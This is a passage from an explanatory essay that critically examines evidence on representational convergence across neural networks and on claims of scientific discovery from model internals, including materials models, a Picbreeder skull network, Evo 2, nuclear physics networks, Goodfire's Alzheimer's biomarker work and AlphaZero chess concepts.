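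This is far stronger agreement than 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, and chance cannot explain it. But these models have much more in common than an image model and a language model do, because they all represent English text and serve similar purposes. On medical records, which differ from the translator's training texts, accuracy between models of different families fell to between 1 and 60 per cent. With CLIP, it ranged from almost zero to 72 per cent, and that test used CLIP's vectors for texts, not images. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. The experiment shows that many models arrange English texts in a similar way, but it cannot show how much of that arrangement comes from the things the texts are about.

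### Molecules and materials

Comparing scientific models reduces the influence of human language. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of characters, others as the positions of its atoms in space. The study used up to 50,000 structures per dataset and only each model's last hidden layer, so small samples and searching over layers should be less serious problems than in the image–text studies.

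Models given strings and models given atomic positions represented small molecules more similarly than image and language models represent pictures. For these molecules, the string nearly determines the positions, so both kinds of input contain almost the same information. On materials, the more accurately a model predicted energy, the more it resembled the most accurate model, UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

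Their own results suggest a simpler explanation for part of the trend. On familiar materials, models trained on the same data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture did. UMA Medium was trained partly on OMat24, which also supplied the test materials. Other models trained on OMat24 would therefore tend to be more accurate on the test and more similar to UMA Medium, whether or not they had learned anything general about matter.

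Models can also agree because their training labels come from the same method. Many of these models are trained to predict energies that chemists calculated with density functional theory, an approximate method based on quantum mechanics. If the approximation is inaccurate for some material, the models can all learn the same error.

On large molecules unlike those in their training data, nearly all the materials models predicted poorly, yet their activations contained almost the same information. On these molecules, the models grouped by architecture instead of training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on a representation that leaves out important chemistry. Models can therefore agree closely because they all fail in the same way. MACE-OFF, by contrast, predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its activations had little in common with those of the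 other accurate models.

### One skull, two networks

Two small networks that draw the same picture are the clearest evidence that performance does not determine internal structure. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took one of them from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. It draws a skull, which nobody had set out to produce. A visitor to the site saw 15 images, chose the most interesting as parents, and received a new generation with random changes to the networks behind them.

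Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel draws the whole image. Researchers can plot each neuron's activity the same way, so they can see everything the network computes.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the Picbreeder skull network into layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers from random weights in the usual way, by gradually reducing its error, until its skull looked identical. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show disordered, patchy patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output.

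In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. Changing a single weight in the trained network distorts the image without any recognisable pattern. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it computes the two halves of the face separately, and *entangled*, because changing one feature disturbs others.

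The disorder remained when the trained network was examined in other ways. Combining its neurons along their main directions of variation revealed no hidden order, and changing its weights in random directions still produced distortions. The disorder also appeared in networks with a more standard type of neuron.

The two networks produce the same colour for every input, so neither tests of performance on the skull nor code lengths could distinguish them. If networks converge, something about training must select one solution among many that perform equally well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a proof that this happens in deep linear networks, which have several layers but compute only weighted sums. In these networks, ordinary training in small random steps favours solutions that match one another up to a rotation, while most equally good solutions do not.

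The skull is weaker evidence about large models. The argument for convergence is that fewer solutions work for many tasks, but the skull network has only one task, drawing a single image. It also receives every pixel during training, so it never has to generalise. The order in the Picbreeder network also has special sources, since visitors chose images whose features they recognised, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before a face did. In an earlier experiment, the same evolutionary method produced larger networks when it was given a fixed target image, which suggests that the open-ended search mattered more than the method.

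Kumar and colleagues present their claim about large models as a hypothesis. They point to the local rules in Othello-GPT, which resemble the separate halves of the skull. They also report that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three attempts but failed three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 does not make this mistake, but we cannot tell from its answers whether it learned one general way of adding or enough separate ones.

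Evidence that networks share neighbours is compatible with evidence that their weights are tangled, because neighbour scores compare how networks arrange inputs, while changing weights tests how they compute that arrangement. Two networks could place the same pictures close together even if one computed the left and right halves of every face separately. Kumar and colleagues propose training networks to draw two skulls, then four, and eventually trillions, to see whether symmetry moves into the early layers. Measuring shared neighbours in the same networks would show whether they share more neighbours as their internals become more orderly.

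## Learning new facts from the internals of scientific models

Networks can agree and all be wrong, as the materials models were on large molecules. A more direct test of whether a network contains knowledge is to try to learn something from it that nobody knew about cells, atomic nuclei or chess.

Learning new facts from a scientific model's internals is the hardest test because there are no known answers to check against. Researchers can check a probe for latitude against an atlas, but to find an unknown fact they first have to recognise it among everything else in the network.

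Finding a known fact inside a network is a rediscovery. Even a clean recovery of the inverse-square law from an orbit model would be one. Rediscoveries show that a method can find real structure, but the analyst already knew what to look for. A discovery must be previously unknown and confirmed on new data. It should be credited to the network only if a simpler analysis of the raw data would have missed it.

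### The network as a microscope

The idea of learning about the world by looking inside networks owes much to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) set it out when Olah led a team at OpenAI. Hubinger wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah but presents it as his own interpretation. Researchers would train a predictive model on a large body of data, use interpretability tools to work out what it had learned, and decide for themselves what to do with the knowledge. Olah calls such a system a microscope.

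Hubinger explains the idea with Google Translate. People normally use it for its output, the translated sentence. A microscope would instead let them see what the system must have learned about languages in order to translate. In an earlier essay, Olah compared networks to telescopes, which are interesting in themselves but matter mainly for what they reveal about the stars.

Olah proposed the microscope as an alternative to agents, AI systems that act in the world themselves. He thought people working on AI safety had accepted too readily that someone would have to build agents despite their dangers. A microscope takes no actions, so people first encounter a mistake in what it has learned as a hypothesis, which they can test before acting on it. However, this protection depends on how people use the network, because they could also connect it to tools that act.

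According to Hubinger, Olah also doubted that microscopes could compete with agents, and put more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for problems before its release. He expected the concepts inside networks to become clearer as networks approach human ability, and then to become alien while staying clear. If he is right, the concepts that people lack will be the hardest for them to recognise.

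### Known answers inside networks

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, predicts the next letter in DNA sequences from all domains of life. Identifying which species a sequence comes from can improve its predictions. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) tested whether the model's activations also reflect how closely species are related. The researchers used more than 2,400 species of bacteria and an existing family tree, where the distance between two species is the length of the branches that connect them. Those lengths are based on mutations in 120 genes.

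The same gene in two related species has nearly the same letters, so it would produce similar activations in almost any network. To avoid this, the researchers took random stretches of 4,000 letters from each genome. They averaged the activations over the second half of each stretch to get one point per species, then linked each point to its 27 nearest neighbours. The shortest path between two species through these links grew roughly in line with their distance on the family tree, except at the largest distances. Nearly all of those involved one unusual order of bacteria that have very small genomes and no cell walls.

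The researchers then fitted a linear map to ten dimensions so that the similarity of two species would match their distance on the tree. The correlation was 0.98 for the species used in the fitting and about 0.9 when they left out whole branches. Leaving out whole branches makes this a fairly demanding test of whether the distances can be decoded.

The result is still a rediscovery, because the known tree was the reference for comparison throughout. Goodfire's later essay (2026) says that "the entire tree of life lies on a complex manifold", but the experiment included only bacteria.

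Much simpler statistics may contain most of the same information. Related bacteria tend to use similar proportions of the four DNA letters and similar short combinations of them. Goodfire found that the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters predict a species' position in the ten dimensions with a correlation of about 0.9. There are only 340 such combinations (4 + 16 + 64 + 256), and counting how often each occurs doesn't require a neural network. The missing comparison is to fit the same kind of map to these counts and test it on the same held-out branches. If it did as well as the map from the activations, Evo 2 would have added little to what the counts already provide.

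Distances are also only a summary of a family tree. Two trees can have similar distances overall but disagree about which species split off first, so a stricter test would build a tree from the activations and compare its branches with the known ones. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that existing protein language models consistently fail to recover evolutionary trees, even though they predict hidden parts of proteins well. This does not contradict the Evo 2 result, because those models are trained on protein sequences rather than DNA, but it shows that a model can predict sequences well without recovering the tree accurately.

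Evo 2 could still lead to a discovery if its activations placed a species on a different branch of the evolutionary tree than the database did, and new genetic evidence then showed that the database was wrong.

Physicists have tried something similar with atomic nuclei. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained small networks to predict properties of nuclei, such as the energy that holds them together, from the number of protons Z and the number of neutrons N. A formula from the 1930s already gives a good approximation of this binding energy:

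B = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z²/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ

Here A is the total number of particles, Z + N. Each particle adds binding energy by attracting its neighbours. The total is reduced because particles at the surface have fewer neighbours, protons repel one another, and an unequal mix of protons and neutrons is less tightly bound. The last term, δ, is positive when Z and N are both even and negative when both are odd. Kitouni and colleagues found that the networks arranged the particle numbers in a spiral, and that parts of the activations resembled terms of this formula and patterns from the later theory of nuclear shells.

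Training on the data alone produced recognisable pieces of both theories, which is striking because the network had been given neither. But the researchers recognised these pieces because they already knew the physics, and anyone who has the formula can fit its constants directly to a table of measured energies. The network would be a more convincing source of new physics if it contained an additional term that physicists did not know and that improved predictions for nuclei measured later.

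Protein models come a little closer to yielding new knowledge because the databases that describe proteins are incomplete. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a model that predicts missing amino acids in a protein's sequence, and found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where proteins bind to other molecules. These matches are rediscoveries, since the labels came from an existing database.

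Other features matched nothing in the database. They could represent biology that nobody has described, or they could be artifacts of the autoencoder. A label missing from the database is easier to test for. If a feature responds to proteins with a certain binding site and also to a protein whose entry doesn't mention one, the entry may be incomplete, and an experiment can check whether the site is there. Simon and Zou propose using features to fill such gaps. Biologists already fill them by comparing new sequences with known protein families, so the features would add knowledge only if they found correct labels that those comparisons miss.

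### A candidate discovery in blood samples

The most ambitious claim concerns Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire says it found a new class of biomarkers for detecting the disease by reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Its *Life Sciences* page calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from such work. Goodfire did the work for Prima Mente, the company that built the model, according to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*. The detailed evidence is Goodfire's own account, which the newsletter Decoding Bio dates to January 2026 in *BioByte 146*. The trade publication GEN repeats the claim but adds no outside check.

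When cells die, some of their DNA ends up in the blood as short fragments. Inside a cell, DNA winds around spools of protein called nucleosomes, which protect it from being cut. About 147 letters of DNA fit around the core of a spool, or 167 with the stretch that links it to the next one. Fragment lengths therefore partly reflect how the DNA was packed and how the cell died.

Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters. It learned to predict human DNA together with methylation, the chemical marks that help to control which genes are active. The company then trained a classifier to combine the activations for a person's many fragments into a prediction of whether that person has Alzheimer's. The data came from 81 people at Oxford, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the researchers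 worked out what the classifier relied on:

1. They fitted probes to the last layer of Pleiades. Methylation and fragment length were easy to read, while a fragment's location in the genome was harder.
2. They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
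3. They built a much simpler classifier that does not use Pleiades at all. It started from seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which makes 2,478 candidates. They resampled the training group 100 times and kept the 11 candidates selected in at least 90 of the samples.
4. They tested this classifier on 25 people from a separate study.

They also applied the same selection to two kinds of measure from earlier research, one based on methylation and the other on estimates of which cell types the fragments came from. The table shows each classifier's AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

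| Measures used | AUROC | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Decoding Bio reports an AUROC of 0.82 for Pleiades itself. If the two tests are comparable, a short list of ordinary measurements does about as well as the 7-billion-parameter model.

Geometry played a smaller part in discovering the biomarkers than Goodfire's essay suggests when it says that the company found them "as a clean curve". According to the company's detailed account, the nine features already pointed to fragment length before the researchers plotted the curve. The curve mainly helped them choose which ranges of length to measure, and these were consistent with what biologists already knew about nucleosomes.

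The interpretation of the curve is also rather loose. Goodfire's results section describes 167 letters as a point of minimum curvature, while its discussion lists the same length among the peaks. Both passages treat this as a sign that the model represents the length in a special way. If both high and low curvature can count as a match with biology, a match is weak evidence of biological knowledge. Fragment length is also just the number of DNA letters in the input, so the model may produce a smooth curve for it without having learned any biology. The same plot for an untrained copy of Pleiades would show how much of the curve comes from training.

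### Was the signal new?

Other researchers had already linked fragment patterns to Alzheimer's. The review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* describes an exploratory study that compared patients with healthy older people. Both groups had similar total amounts of DNA in the blood, but patients had significantly fewer fragments of about 166 and about 500 letters. Stancheva, Toncheva and Karachanak-Yankova (2025), in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, also report different fragmentation patterns in patients and suggest using them as a diagnostic sign, possibly based on the same study. Their review appeared in August 2025, five months before Goodfire's post.

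Goodfire may be right that nobody had systematically explored such patterns in Alzheimer's, but "previously unknown" is too strong for the whole class of biomarker. The 11 particular measures may still be new. For each person, the researchers ranked the 354 regions against one another, so the classifier relies on where in the genome fragments are unusually short. Shortening all of a person's fragments equally would not change the ranking.

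This could also explain a result that seems to count against the claim. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people and found a median fragment length of 167 letters in patients and 165 in healthy people, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). The overall median can stay the same while the pattern across regions changes.

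A simpler analysis could have found the signal, since the final classifier is itself a simple analysis of the raw data. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths for early detection, and someone could have tried the same measures on Alzheimer's without examining a network's internals. Analyzing Pleiades gave the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most, a reason to look at fragment lengths first. Goodfire calls this contribution "hypothesis triage", which is a much more modest and better supported description than calling it the discovery of a new class of biomarkers.

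Even the value of the triage is uncertain without a fair comparison. One team could choose measures with the network's help and another with an ordinary statistical screen of the same 81 people, and both sets of measures could then be tested on new patients. The poor results for methylation can't fully replace this comparison, because they come from Goodfire's own version of the method. Stancheva and colleagues describe a study in which methylation patterns identified every participant with Alzheimer's.

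### Will it hold in new patients?

The test on 25 people from another study is the best evidence for the biomarkers, but it is very small. If 12 of them were patients and 13 were healthy, moving one patient from the highest score to the lowest would reverse 13 of the 156 patient-healthy pairs and lower the AUROC by 0.08. The intervals for fragment length and methylation also overlap between 0.56 and 0.79, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

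Selecting measures in the training group protects less against chance findings than the 90 per cent rule suggests. With 2,478 candidates and 81 people, some measures will separate patients from the rest by chance. Resampling draws on the same 81 people each time, so it will often select those measures again, and only testing them on new people can show that the separation was due to chance.

Fragment length could also differ for reasons other than the disease. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* found that fragment sizes change with age in a sample of 1,446 people. Prima Mente matched patients and healthy people by age and sex in the group of 81, which deals with this problem. According to the review of fragment research, the share of short fragments in healthy people rises within half an hour of eating and falls again within two hours, and blood tubes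 and laboratory procedures can also distort the patterns. Ranking regions within each person removes effects that are the same across the genome, but not those that affect some regions more than others.

The classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier detects Alzheimer's rather than brain disease in general. The classifier could instead have picked up some peculiarity of the Alzheimer's samples, in which case it would also fail on Parkinson's samples collected in another way.

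Goodfire acknowledges most of these limits. It says interpretability reveals which features drive a prediction, but not whether they reflect the disease or how the data were collected, and that validation in larger groups is under way. GEN reports that Pleiades is also running in a clinical study at 15 UK sites. That study could also test the biomarkers if it reports the 11 length measures separately from the full model. Explaining why fragments from certain regions are shorter in patients would take laboratory work on cells.

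### Concepts that people can learn

Findings can be checked faster in chess than in medicine, because a strong program can judge a move within seconds. Chess programs also play far beyond human level, where Olah expected concepts to become alien. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Unlike the other models here, it learned to win and not just to predict data, but its network also contains structure that people can try to read.

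Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separate the lines of play it selects from those it rejects. They treated each direction as a possible concept and kept those that were both teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if another network improved after training on examples of it, and as new if it was easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than human ones.

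Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried to solve another set. All four did better on the second set than on the first. The concepts had no names or explanations, so the grandmasters had to work them out from the examples.

The analysts did not know in advance what they would find, so this result is closer to discovery than a match with a known tree or formula is. It is less clear what the grandmasters learned, because AlphaZero's own choices counted as the correct answers and the players may partly have got used to its style. With four players and no comparison group, practice could also account for some of the improvement.

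Players have long learned from chess programs by studying their games, without access to their activations. The grandmasters also saw only positions and moves, but the positions were chosen using AlphaZero's activations. To test whether this helped, a second group could study the same number of positions picked at random from AlphaZero's games. If the grandmasters improved more than that group on new positions, as judged by an independent chess program, they would have learned something from the network's internals that they had not learned from watching it play.
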